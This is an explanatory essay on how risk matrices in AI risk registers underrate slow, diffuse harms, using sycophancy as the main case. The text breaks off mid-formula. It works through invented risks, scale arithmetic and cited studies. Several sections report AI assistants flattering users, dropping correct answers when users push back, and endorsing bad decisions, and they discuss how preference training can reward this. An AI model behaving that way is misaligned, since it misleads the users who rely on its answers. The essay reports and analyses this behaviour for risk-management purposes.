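# How risk matrices misrate slow, widespread AI harms such as sycophancy, and how a risk register can record them

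## Risk registers, risk matrices and sycophancy

A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks, each with a rating, an owner and planned measures. Many organisations take the rating from a risk matrix, a grid that combines how likely an event is and how bad it would be into a priority, usually with a colour. Organisations that build or use AI now also use risk matrices to rate the behaviour of their AI systems, but the method suits sycophancy poorly. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A single sycophantic reply seldom does much harm, but a popular assistant gives a great many of them.

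### How a register and its matrix work

An organisation keeps a risk register so that people who took no part in an assessment can see which risks it has found, who is responsible for each and what remains to be done. *Risk Register*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes the register as a central record of current risks, including those the organisation has decided to accept.

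Teams usually score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, which is also called consequence or severity. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), both are rated from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, and a likelihood of 5 means one above 80%. The toolkit also has a table of thresholds for impact. For example, a financial loss under £10,000 is negligible and scores 1, while a loss above £1 million is catastrophic and scores 5. If a risk could have several outcomes, the team either weights them or uses the highest score.

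Both scales are ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. In the toolkit's own bands, for example, a risk at likelihood 5 is more than sixteen times as probable as one at likelihood 1, and a catastrophic financial loss is more than a hundred times as large as a negligible one.

Aona AI's *AI Risk Register Template*, a free document from a company whose software monitors how staff use AI, is an example of everyday practice. It multiplies the same two scales and colours the results as follows.

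| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 5** | 5 green | 10 amber | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 green | 8 amber | 12 amber | 16 red | 20 red |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 green | 6 amber | 9 amber | 12 amber | 15 red |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 green | 4 green | 6 amber | 8 amber | 10 amber |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green |

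A risk's colour determines how the organisation handles it. Green risks need only routine monitoring. An amber risk gets an owner, a treatment plan and a review at least every quarter. A red risk goes to the organisation's leadership, who should deal with it before the AI system is used more widely.

The template's example entry concerns customer service staff who paste customers' account details into public chatbots. Likelihood and impact are both 4, so the inherent risk (the score before controls) is 16, which is red. The entry then lists the controls (software that blocks such pasting, an approved AI workspace and staff training) and their owner, the Head of Security Operations. With these controls, the likelihood falls to 2 and the impact stays at 4, so the residual risk is 8, which is amber.

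Sources differ on which controls to leave out when rating inherent risk. Aona AI's inherent score leaves out all controls, while the Australian government's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance assumes that existing baseline controls are working and leaves out only new ones. This matters for sycophancy because a developer may already have trained its model to resist flattery, and two assessors could score the same product differently if only one of them counted that training. Assessors following the Australian procedure also don't multiply scores. They pick the two categories and read the rating directly from the grid.

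Aona AI's scales are designed for separate incidents, mainly data exposure. Likelihood 4 means several times a year, and likelihood 5 means monthly or more often, or already observed. All five impact descriptions mention data exposure, and only the highest mentions harm to individuals. The template's 30 ready-made risks do not include sycophancy. The closest is that staff stop challenging an AI system's output, which scores 4 × 3 = 12 and is rated amber.

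Assessors choose the two numbers largely by judgement. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, describe teams that receive broad guidance and then rely on intuition and their knowledge of the case. They add that assessors often have a reason to score low, because a high rating can delay a launch or require spending on controls. They propose replacing the two overall judgements with 64 narrower factors that an assessor can document, such as whether anyone has tested for bias. This should make scores easier to audit, but the assessor must still decide exactly what to score.

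### What counts as sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the model validates something that it ought to correct, qualify or resist. The definition leaves out appropriate agreement because a user who is right should be told so, and a user in distress may need acknowledgement more than argument. To measure the rate of sycophancy, somebody must therefore judge whether the agreement in each reply was appropriate before counting it.

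The behaviour takes several forms, and three of them will do here.

Factual agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to recognise. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an exchange in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied that this did not seem right, the model apologised and changed its answer to India.

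A second form of sycophancy is praise. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. Comments on the same text were frequently warmer when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

The third form is validation of a bad decision. For example, a man writes that he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant without looking at its accounts, and the assistant praises his loyalty. Such cases have no answer key, so researchers need another way to judge the response. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applies one such test to several models. The test uses 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, so a model that tells the poster otherwise counts as sycophantic.

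One reply can combine these forms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and receives both agreement and a compliment. The paper treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, and a register should do the same, because a wrong sum, an inflated compliment and an endorsed bad decision lead to different harms. An entry labelled only "sycophancy" doesn't show which one the score refers to.

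### Why training encourages it

The standard explanation of sycophancy starts with how developers use human approval in training. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people comparing replies even slightly favor those that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and training reinforces it in the assistant.

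*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 presented sycophancy as a bias resulting from RLHF. But as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the same 2022 work found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before RLHF, which neither added to this tendency nor removed it. Sharma and colleagues then examined which reply people chose in 15,000 pairs. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features and checked which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour.

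Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed mathematically how training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic. Under light training, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls if they earn a lower one. The size of the shift also depends on how undecided the model was beforehand, since a model that nearly always corrects the mistake produces few agreeing replies for the training to promote. To test how often agreement earns the higher reward, they took questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Users noticed sycophancy in GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew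 an update for excessive flattery, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Preference training can increase sycophancy, but it is probably not the main source. Yang and colleagues measured three small open models after each stage of training. On every test, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Much of the earlier sycophancy appeared when the models learned from example conversations. However, larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote a sizable share of those examples, so human approval may have contributed indirectly.

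Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models and found that when sycophancy appears depends on the behaviour. Every model deferred to claims in the question from the start. Dropping a correct answer once the user objects was largely absent at the start but present in every version that had received further training.

Human choices between replies also favour the more agreeable one only slightly. In three collections of these choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable reply won more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. They found that user profiles had a stronger effect. Placing one directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An organisation that deploys someone else's model has no say in how the developer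 trained it, but it often decides whether the assistant keeps a profile of each user.

### Slow harm and diffuse harm

People who worry about sycophancy tend to call its harm slow and diffuse, which are separate properties. A slow harm builds up over time, while a diffuse harm falls on many people, each of whom bears a small part or a small chance of it.

A harm can be slow or diffuse without being both. If a woman complains about her sister to an assistant every evening for a year, and her grievance hardens a little with each sympathetic reply, the harm is slow but falls on only two people, or perhaps a family. A breach that exposes a million users' records overnight is fast, and the harm is also diffuse if each user loses a few hours sorting out passwords and bank cards. Sycophancy across a whole user base may be diffuse without being slow for any one user. The man with the restaurant may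 lose his savings within the month, and other users make other bad decisions in the days that follow.

Slowness makes the likelihood score unreliable, because the UK toolkit defines a risk as "a potential future event" and damage that accumulates does not happen on a particular date. Diffuseness makes the severity score unreliable, because each case looks trivial to whoever reviews it and nobody records the total. To assess a slow harm, an assessor needs observations of the same people over months. Assessing a diffuse one requires a good count of how many people the behaviour reaches and how often.

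Risks can be acute or chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event that calls for a response, such as a breach. A chronic risk is a continuing process that does damage over time. Sycophancy in a widely used assistant is chronic, even if it harms some users quickly.

### Two invented risks

Two made-up risks, one chronic and one acute, serve as examples for the matrix. Their figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real product.

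| | Risk A: an assistant validates bad decisions | Risk B: a data breach |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1 billion advice conversations a year, among 100 million users | 10% chance in a year |
| What goes wrong | 5% of the conversations validate a bad decision | The breach affects 1 million users |
| Who comes to harm | 1% of those validations cause a harm that would not otherwise have happened | Every affected user |
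| Loss in each case | One healthy day | Half a healthy day |

Both harms are diffuse. Risk B spreads the damage so that each affected user bears a small part of it. Any one conversation has a small chance of causing damage under Risk A, and most users notice nothing.

A healthy day is 1/365 of a healthy life-year, which is one year of life in full health. Using this unit, we can compare a stressful week after a breach with the results of bad advice. The condition "would not otherwise have happened" refers to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI behaviour. Losses do not count towards Risk A if the person would have made the same bad decision whatever the assistant replied.

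The organisation in the example scores both risks over one year, on scales from 1 to 5. Likelihood 1 means a chance under 1%, likelihood 2 means 1 to 20%, and likelihood 5 means over 80%. Severity 1 is trivial harm to one person. Severity 4 is harm to between 100,000 and 10 million people, with no minimum harm per person.

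## Why likelihood and severity scores put risks in the wrong order

A reviewer who judges Risk A by a single conversation sees trivial harm to one person and rates its severity 1. Some harm of this kind is certain to happen within the year, so the likelihood is 5 and the score is 5 × 1 = 5, which is green on Aona AI's grid. Risk B has likelihood 2 and severity 4, so it scores 8, which is amber. As a result, Risk B, the breach, gets an owner and a treatment plan, while Risk A, the assistant that validates bad decisions, gets routine monitoring.

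On average, though, Risk A does ten times as much damage. It causes 1 billion × 5% × 1% = 500,000 harms a year, and people lose one healthy day to each. In the breach, 1 million users would lose half a healthy day each, which also makes 500,000 days, but the breach has only a 10% chance of happening, so its yearly average is 50,000 days.

Risk matrices misrate slow, widespread harms partly because people score one conversation instead of a year of them. But a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order when everyone agrees on what to count, mostly for mathematical reasons. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) set out the main ones. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) later described 24 problems, from the choice of factors to decisions based on the final ranking. A few, such as overlooking an important factor, can affect any method, but most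 come from the scales and the grid.

### Multiplying ranks

Likelihood and severity scores are ordinal, so multiplying them has no mathematical meaning. Krisper bases this argument on Stevens's classification of scales, in which adding and subtracting require equal steps, as in temperature, and multiplying requires a true zero, as in weight. Attaching numbers to words such as "likely" and "moderate" makes multiplying them look natural, but the numbers are still only names for the categories.

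Krisper's table of possible labels for five categories includes 1 to 5, 0 to 4, −2 to 2, 5 down to 1, and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. All of them keep the categories in order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one. The example below applies three of them to the same three risks.

| | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Labels 5 to 1 (lowest product is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
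| **Likelihood 5, severity 1** | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| **Likelihood 2, severity 3** | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| **Likelihood 2, severity 4** | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The frequent, trivial harm ranks last with the usual labels, ties for first with the doubling labels, and ranks first when the labels run downwards. If the labels run from 0 to 4, every harm in the lowest severity category scores zero, however often it happens. If they run from −2 to 2, the rarest and mildest risk scores 4, the same score as the most frequent and most severe risk.

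Some organisations add the ranks instead, which can change the order of the risks. A risk at likelihood 5 and severity 1 ranks above one at likelihood 2 and severity 3 if we add (6 to 5), but below it if we multiply (5 to 6). Talbot (2017), who adds the ranks in his example matrix in *What's right with risk matrices?*, is therefore wrong to say that multiplying would give the same priorities.

The order of risks can also depend on how likelihood and consequence are weighted. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the consequence rank. Wall found no explanation for the weights. With them, an almost certain, negligible outcome and an unlikely, serious one both score 2.6. With equal weights, the almost certain outcome would score 3.0 and the unlikely one 2.5.

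### Range compression

Range compression means giving the same rating to risks whose real sizes differ greatly. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from £100,000 to £1 million. A risk at the bottom of both ranges has an expected loss of £1,000 and a risk at the top of both has an expected loss of £100,000, but they get the same score and colour. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for safety managers, describes this hundredfold spread as normal for a cell when each category is ten times the one below.

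The cell that holds Risk B is much wider. It runs from a 1% chance of harming 100,000 people to a 20% chance of harming 10 million, so the expected number of people harmed varies by a factor of 2,000 within the cell. Differences in how much each person suffers could widen the range further.

A category with no upper limit can hide even larger differences. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a scale on which every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6. A loss of $50 billion, about what BP lost through the Macondo oil well blowout, gets the same score as one about 2,500 times smaller. For diffuse harm, the problem is in the lowest category. An assessor may call both a lost minute and a lost day trivial, but a day is 1,440 times as long, and over millions of users that difference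 determines whether there is a problem.

Real data show the same compression. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, rated twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. They took frequencies mostly from blood donors and gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. For the infections their matrix coloured green, frequency multiplied by severity ranged from 0.003 to 3, so the largest green risk was a thousand times the smallest.

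Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix cannot order two risks that share a cell. When risks fall in different cells, the ranges of those cells often overlap, so the risk with the lower rating may be the larger one.

### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

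Cox illustrated this reversal with two fuel leaks, and Krisper retells the example. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The severity of a one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak is rated medium. A ten-pound spill is marginal or even critical, so the second is rated high. But over a week the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

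In this example, one leak happens 840 times as often as the other, but both are in the top frequency category, so only the size of a single spill can distinguish their ratings. Sycophancy has the same problem on any scale that stops at "monthly or more often". The engineers could avoid it by rating a week's leakage instead of one spill.

Reversals also happen in the middle of a matrix. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve, because a more severe harm must be less likely for the expected loss to stay the same. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow that curve. So where a higher-rated cell borders a lower-rated one, some risks just inside the higher-rated cell will have a smaller expected loss than some just outside it.

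Reversals are worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe risks tend to be rare. Vatanpour and colleagues explain how Cox, who called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, demonstrated this with a four-cell matrix. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with everything above 0.5 counting as high. The matrix rates a risk medium if it is high on only one scale and low if it is high on neither. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so it is medium, and its expected loss (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A risk at 0.375 on both scales is low, but its expected loss is about 0.14. Every medium risk on this line has an expected loss below 0.125 and no low risk does, so the matrix gets every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong, while choosing at random would get half of them right.

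A register for an AI assistant probably has a similar pattern, since most daily harms are mild and large breaches are rare. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the pattern in many other registers too, because organisations already work to make their most serious hazards rare.

Their infection data had a strong negative correlation between frequency and severity (−0.81), yet the matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly. They found a reversal, where the risk with the higher rating has the lower expected loss, only after generating four more risks from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common virus with an expected loss of 3 was rated low. The problem was therefore real but limited in this case. The test was also weak, because the data contained no high or very high risks. The matrix probably also did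 well because it used tenfold categories, which suit risks of very different sizes better than equal steps do.

### Why the mildest harms cannot be red

Cox also asked what we could reasonably expect from a matrix that cannot order every pair correctly. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains his three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. Cox calls this weak consistency.
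- A small increase in likelihood and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red. Cox calls this betweenness.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. He applies this condition, consistent colouring, only to red and green, since no grid could satisfy it everywhere.

Weak consistency is a minimal requirement, but if the scales start at zero, it rules out a red rating for any harm in the mildest category.

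For example, suppose a matrix has probability from 0 to 100% and severity from 0 to 100, each divided into five equal categories. The cell for the least probable and least severe risks is green. It includes a risk with a 10% probability and severity 10, whose expected loss is 1. The cell for the most probable but least severe risks covers probabilities from 80% to 100% and severities from 0 to 20. It includes a risk with a 90% probability and severity 1, whose expected loss is 0.9. If this second cell were red, the matrix would rate a smaller risk red and a larger one green, which would violate weak consistency.

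Changing the size of the categories makes no difference. The lowest severity category reaches down to zero, so it always contains harms mild enough to have a smaller expected loss than some green risk. Replacing probability with the number of events a year doesn't help either. A harm that happens a million times more often than a green risk still has a smaller expected loss if it is more than a million times milder, and the lowest severity category includes harms that mild. The same argument with likelihood and severity swapped shows that the rarest risks can't be red, however severe they are.

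If the other two conditions also hold, the entire lowest-severity column and lowest-likelihood row must be green, and the column and row next to them may not contain any red. For a three-colour matrix with three or four categories on each scale, only one colouring is possible.

Aona AI's grid meets these requirements. Its lowest-impact column is all green, and its second column has no red. Once the reviewer puts Risk A in the lowest severity category, it is therefore rated green however often it occurs. Recolouring that cell red would not fix this, because it would break the rule that red risks are larger than green ones. The rule is sensible for the cell as a whole, since most harms that an assistant could cause a million times a year may be negligible, but the matrix gives those harms the same rating as a million lost days.

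### Logarithmic scales

The result depends on scales that start at zero. On a logarithmic scale, each category is larger than the one below by a fixed factor, usually ten, so the lowest category starts above zero.

Suppose an organisation's lowest frequency category is 0.1 to 1 harms per year, and its lowest severity category is 1 to 10 healthy days lost per harm. The cell that combines them contains expected losses of no more than 10 healthy days a year. A harm in the same severity category that occurs at least 100,000 times a year causes the loss of at least 100,000 healthy days a year. The organisation can colour the first cell green and the cell for the frequent harm red without breaking weak consistency.

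Adding ranks also makes sense when the scales are logarithmic, because adding the logarithms of two quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence's page includes a matrix of this type from the International Maritime Organization, with seven frequency levels and four severity levels. A minor harm at the highest frequency scores 7 + 1 = 8, the same as a catastrophic harm at frequency 4 and more than a catastrophic but remote harm, which scores 7.

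Risk A causes 500,000 harms a year, which is frequency category 7 on the organisation's new scales. Each harm is the loss of one healthy day, which is severity category 1, so Risk A scores 7 + 1 = 8. Risk B has a frequency of about 0.1 a year (category 1) and people would lose 500,000 healthy days if it happened (category 6), so it scores 1 + 6 = 7 and now correctly ranks below Risk A.

The order is right partly by luck. A score of 7 covers expected losses from 10,000 to 1 million healthy days a year, and a score of 8 covers 100,000 to 10 million, so these scores could still misorder two risks that differ almost tenfold. Narrower categories would reduce the overlap. If each category were three times the one below, a cell would cover a factor of nine instead of a hundred, but a scale covering a millionfold range would need 13 categories instead of six. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine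 (2012) recommends logarithmic matrices because they distinguish better between hazards of very different sizes, and says they ease some of the limitations of ordinary matrices.

A logarithmic matrix also helps with frequent harm only if its frequency scale goes beyond certainty to measure how many times the harm will happen. On the UK toolkit's probability scale, a harm that will happen once in the year and one that will happen half a million times both score 5, and changing only the severity scale would not separate them. Assessors must also keep harms below the severity scale's minimum out of its lowest category, one day. If they put every passing annoyance there, the category extends down to zero again.

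### Practice in the oil industry

In a 2013 conference paper summarised in JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how engineers use risk matrices. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527. They removed 120 from before 2000, then kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use. After they removed papers that repeated the same example, 30 remained.

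Most of the 30 papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones. The people who wrote these papers recommended the method, so the errors probably don't come from careless or reluctant users. The team also looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions about risk and found none.

They described three flaws that they had not seen in earlier work. The first is that the direction of the scores is arbitrary. Five of the 30 papers gave the worst risks the lowest numbers, and the rest gave them the highest. As the table of labels above shows, this choice alone can move a risk from last place to first.

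Category boundaries can also change the ranking. The team scaled the category widths by a single factor and found that the ranking usually depended on that factor, although not when higher scores meant worse consequences. If the organisation raised the lower limit of severity 4 from 100,000 people to 2 million, the score for the breach in Risk B would fall from 8 to 6, even though the breach would be just as likely and affect just as many people.

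Their remaining criticism is that distances on the matrix do not match the actual differences between the risks. To measure this mismatch, they borrowed the lie factor from work on misleading graphs, where it compares the size of a difference as drawn with its size in the data. They could not calculate it for any of the 30 papers because none gave enough figures, so a reader of those papers couldn't have checked the rankings either.

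The people who choose the categories also introduce errors. Wall cites research showing that people treat probabilities below about 5% as zero and those from about 92% to 99% as certain. If so, assessors could easily dismiss Risk A, in which a user of the assistant has at most a 0.5% chance of harm in a year. Krisper gives another example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Assessors can rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and switching between the two can change the score completely. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the category boundaries may choose estimates that attract less attention from management.

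### How people read a matrix

Even a correct matrix is of little use if readers misjudge the differences between its cells. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do, in two online experiments based on the UK's National Risk Register, the government's assessment of accidental and malicious risks to the country. Each likelihood category in the register's matrix is five times as probable as the one below it, but the categories are labelled 1 to 5.

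The researchers first randomly assigned 1,426 adults, representative of the UK population by age and sex, to one of four formats: the standard matrix, a version with square cells, a version whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner, or a paragraph of text. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. People with the standard matrix answered 7.6 correctly on average and those with text answered 7.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only people with the growing-cell version did significantly better than those with text, and their average of 7.75 was a small improvement.

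The second experiment had 1,273 new participants and also varied the labels. Some people saw 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. People with the usual labels averaged 7.61 correct answers out of 18, and people with the proportional labels averaged 10.39. A few questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the second group could read directly from the axis. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers repeated the analysis without these questions.

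Explaining the scale therefore helped less than printing it on the axis, and even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. The participants were members of the public and few had used a matrix, so a professional risk team might do better. But the directors who read a register are not always specialists, and one who sees likelihood 5 as slightly more than likelihood 4 will underrate the kind of harm that a popular assistant causes.

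*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research, says that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used the group's redesigned matrix. It recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. In later experiments by Proto and colleagues, people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and those who were good with numbers showed this bias most. This evidence is preliminary. The blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the effect did not appear consistently when they compared different levels of impact. If the effect is real, it would put measures against sycophancy at a disadvantage on a grid like Aona AI's. Reducing Risk B from likelihood 2 to likelihood 1 turns it from amber to green, while Risk A is already green and stays green whatever the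 team does.

### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot, who helped build a risk-assessment platform, concedes most of Cox's criticisms, including that the numbers show only relative order. He still argues that a matrix is quick, keeps a workshop on track and makes people talk about their risks, which can be more useful than the rating.

His example is a leaking pipe that leaves water on a kitchen floor. The assessors first think a member of staff is unlikely to slip and suffer a minor injury. They then learn from the incident reports that this has happened more than seven times in ten years, and realise that an internal committee would investigate another accident. The rating only rises from very low to low, but the team now knows about the accidents. In a similar meeting about an AI assistant, the team might find that nobody has measured how often it validates bad decisions.

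The UK Ministry of Defence adds that non-specialists understand matrices easily and that one matrix can cover different kinds of harm if the organisation expresses them in a common unit. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise want matrices to inform decisions but not determine them.

Others would give up risk matrices. Krisper argues for fully quantitative methods, and *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 petroleum papers, concludes that the flaws are structural and no redesign can remove them. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) describes coloured grids as especially odd for AI, a field that trains and tests its products with numerical measures. However, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that quantitative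 estimates are only as good as their assumptions.

The thesis goes too far, because better design repairs some of the flaws. If labels are proportional to the real quantities, multiplying them is meaningful and the result is easier to read. With a logarithmic severity scale that has a minimum and a frequency scale that counts events, a mild but very frequent harm can be rated red. Extra categories can separate a loss of $20 million from one of $50 billion. Clear definitions should also reduce disagreement between assessors. Talbot expects independent teams that have such definitions to reach similar ratings, though he reports no test of this. Narrower categories reduce range compression and reversals between neighbouring cells but never eliminate them.

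No matrix design makes a rating a good guide to how much to spend on a risk. The kitchen leak is a low risk, but the organisation should still repair the pipe because a plumber costs so little, and a high risk may have no affordable remedy. Talbot replies that the matrix was never meant to choose remedies, which is the manager's job. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* similarly describes colours as indicators that assist a decision. In Aona AI's template, however, the colour determines whether a risk gets a treatment plan, so discussion of a green risk can end before anyone has considered a cheap fix.

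A matrix's ratings also depend on how the organisation divides its risks into entries. Talbot advises assessors to be precise and, for a slippery floor, to consider separate entries for a minor injury, a major injury and a death. But the UK Ministry of Defence warns against "accident splitting", in which one safety issue becomes several entries that each look less serious. If an organisation splits sycophancy into false agreement, inflated praise and endorsement of bad decisions, each entry might be rated green even if the combined risk would not be.

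A matrix cannot produce that total. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, gives as one of the method's limitations that "risks cannot be aggregated". In a matrix, low risks never add up to a medium one, even when the same risk is repeated many times. The assistant in Risk A validates 50 million bad decisions a year, so someone has to add up the harm before choosing a cell.

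## Choosing what to rate: one reply, one user or all users

Before adding up the harm from Risk A, the assistant that validates bad decisions, an assessor has to choose the unit of assessment, meaning what the two scores refer to. The unit can be one reply (or one conversation, as in the invented example), one user over a period, or all users over a period. Depending on the choice, Risk A scores far below or far above Risk B, the data breach, even though the assistant's behavior is the same.

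### Three scores for Risk A

Suppose three reviewers rate Risk A and each has a different unit in mind.

One reviewer rates a single conversation. Its chance of doing harm is 5% × 1% = 0.05%, so the likelihood score is 1. One person's lost day is trivial, so the severity score is also 1.

A colleague rates the likelihood that such a harm will happen to anyone this year, but rates its severity for one victim. That gives likelihood 5 and severity 1, as in the earlier comparison with the breach.

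The last reviewer counts everyone harmed during the year. The likelihood is again 5, but the severity is 4 because 500,000 people are harmed.

| What the reviewer rates | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Colour on Aona AI's grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A, one conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 | green |
| Risk A, "will this happen at all?", with severity for one person | 5 | 1 | 5 | green |
| Risk A, all users over a year | 5 | 4 | 20 | red |
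| Risk B, all users over a year | 2 | 4 | 8 | amber |

The expected harm each year is about 1,370 healthy life-years for Risk A and 137 for Risk B, so only the reviewer who counted all users ranked the two risks correctly.

The score of 5 is the hardest to defend, because its likelihood refers to the whole user base and its severity to one person. It measures how likely it is that at least one user will lose a day, which is of no use to the organisation. The score of 1 is consistent, because its likelihood and severity both refer to a single conversation, where the risk is tiny. It misleads only when it appears in the same list as a breach rated over a million users.

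### One event or many

Nobody rates a breach by its effect on one customer, but a breach rated that way would also score 1. The breach has a 10% chance of happening and would have a million victims. If those could be any of the assistant's 100 million users, each user has a 0.1% chance (10% × 1%) of losing half a day, which is likelihood 1 and severity 1.

People avoid this with breaches because a breach looks like one event. It has a date and an incident report, and its million victims are counted together. Sycophancy looks like many events with one victim each, so a reviewer naturally rates just one of them.

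Risk register entries are typically based on events, which makes some risks hard to describe accurately, according to IEC's *Risk management* (2019), the second edition of the international standard on risk assessment techniques. The standard also notes that consequences may be impossible to detect at first and then accumulate, so a list of events, consequences and likelihoods cannot always capture a risk. Its sample severity scale for health runs from "first aid only required" to "multiple fatalities", with no obvious place for a million people who each need first aid.

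The standard also warns that a frequent risk with a low impact can have large cumulative consequences and may need a separate analysis because the remedies can be quite different. A company can respond to a breach by fixing the vulnerability and telling its customers, whereas the remedy for a chronic risk such as sycophancy is to change the assistant's general behavior.

Because splitting a risk into more entries changes its ratings, IEC recommends deciding how to group scenarios before ranking them, and grouping them consistently. The UK Ministry of Defence says there is no single correct level at which to select safety issues for a matrix. It adds that ratings of different systems may not be comparable even on the same matrix, because the number of people exposed and the rate of use differ. For example, an assistant with 10,000 users and one with 100 million could get the same rating if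 each is rated per conversation.

The rate of a harm can differ widely depending on whether it is counted by message or by user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. The share of users is higher because a person may send dozens of messages in a week, and one with such signs is enough to include that person. For possible emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures are 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the weekly user rates, based on about 800 million users, into 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of emotional dependence.

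On the example organisation's scales, both 0.01% and 0.07% are likelihood 1, while 560,000 people would be severity 4 if all of them came to harm, which they may not have. The figures describe the state users seem to be in and don't show whether ChatGPT flattered them or made anything worse. OpenAI also cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its system flags some by mistake. But a manager would probably react very differently to "0.01% of messages" than to "560,000 people a week", even though both describe the same finding.

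Engineers still need a rate per reply to compare two versions of a model, and most tests of sycophancy measure this rate. To set priorities, however, the organisation needs the total over all users, with every other entry in the register using the same unit.

### Likelihood stops at certainty

The colleague who scored Risk A at 5 has another problem, which is that her likelihood score cannot go any higher. If each conversation has a chance *p* of causing harm, and conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm in *n* conversations is

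1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

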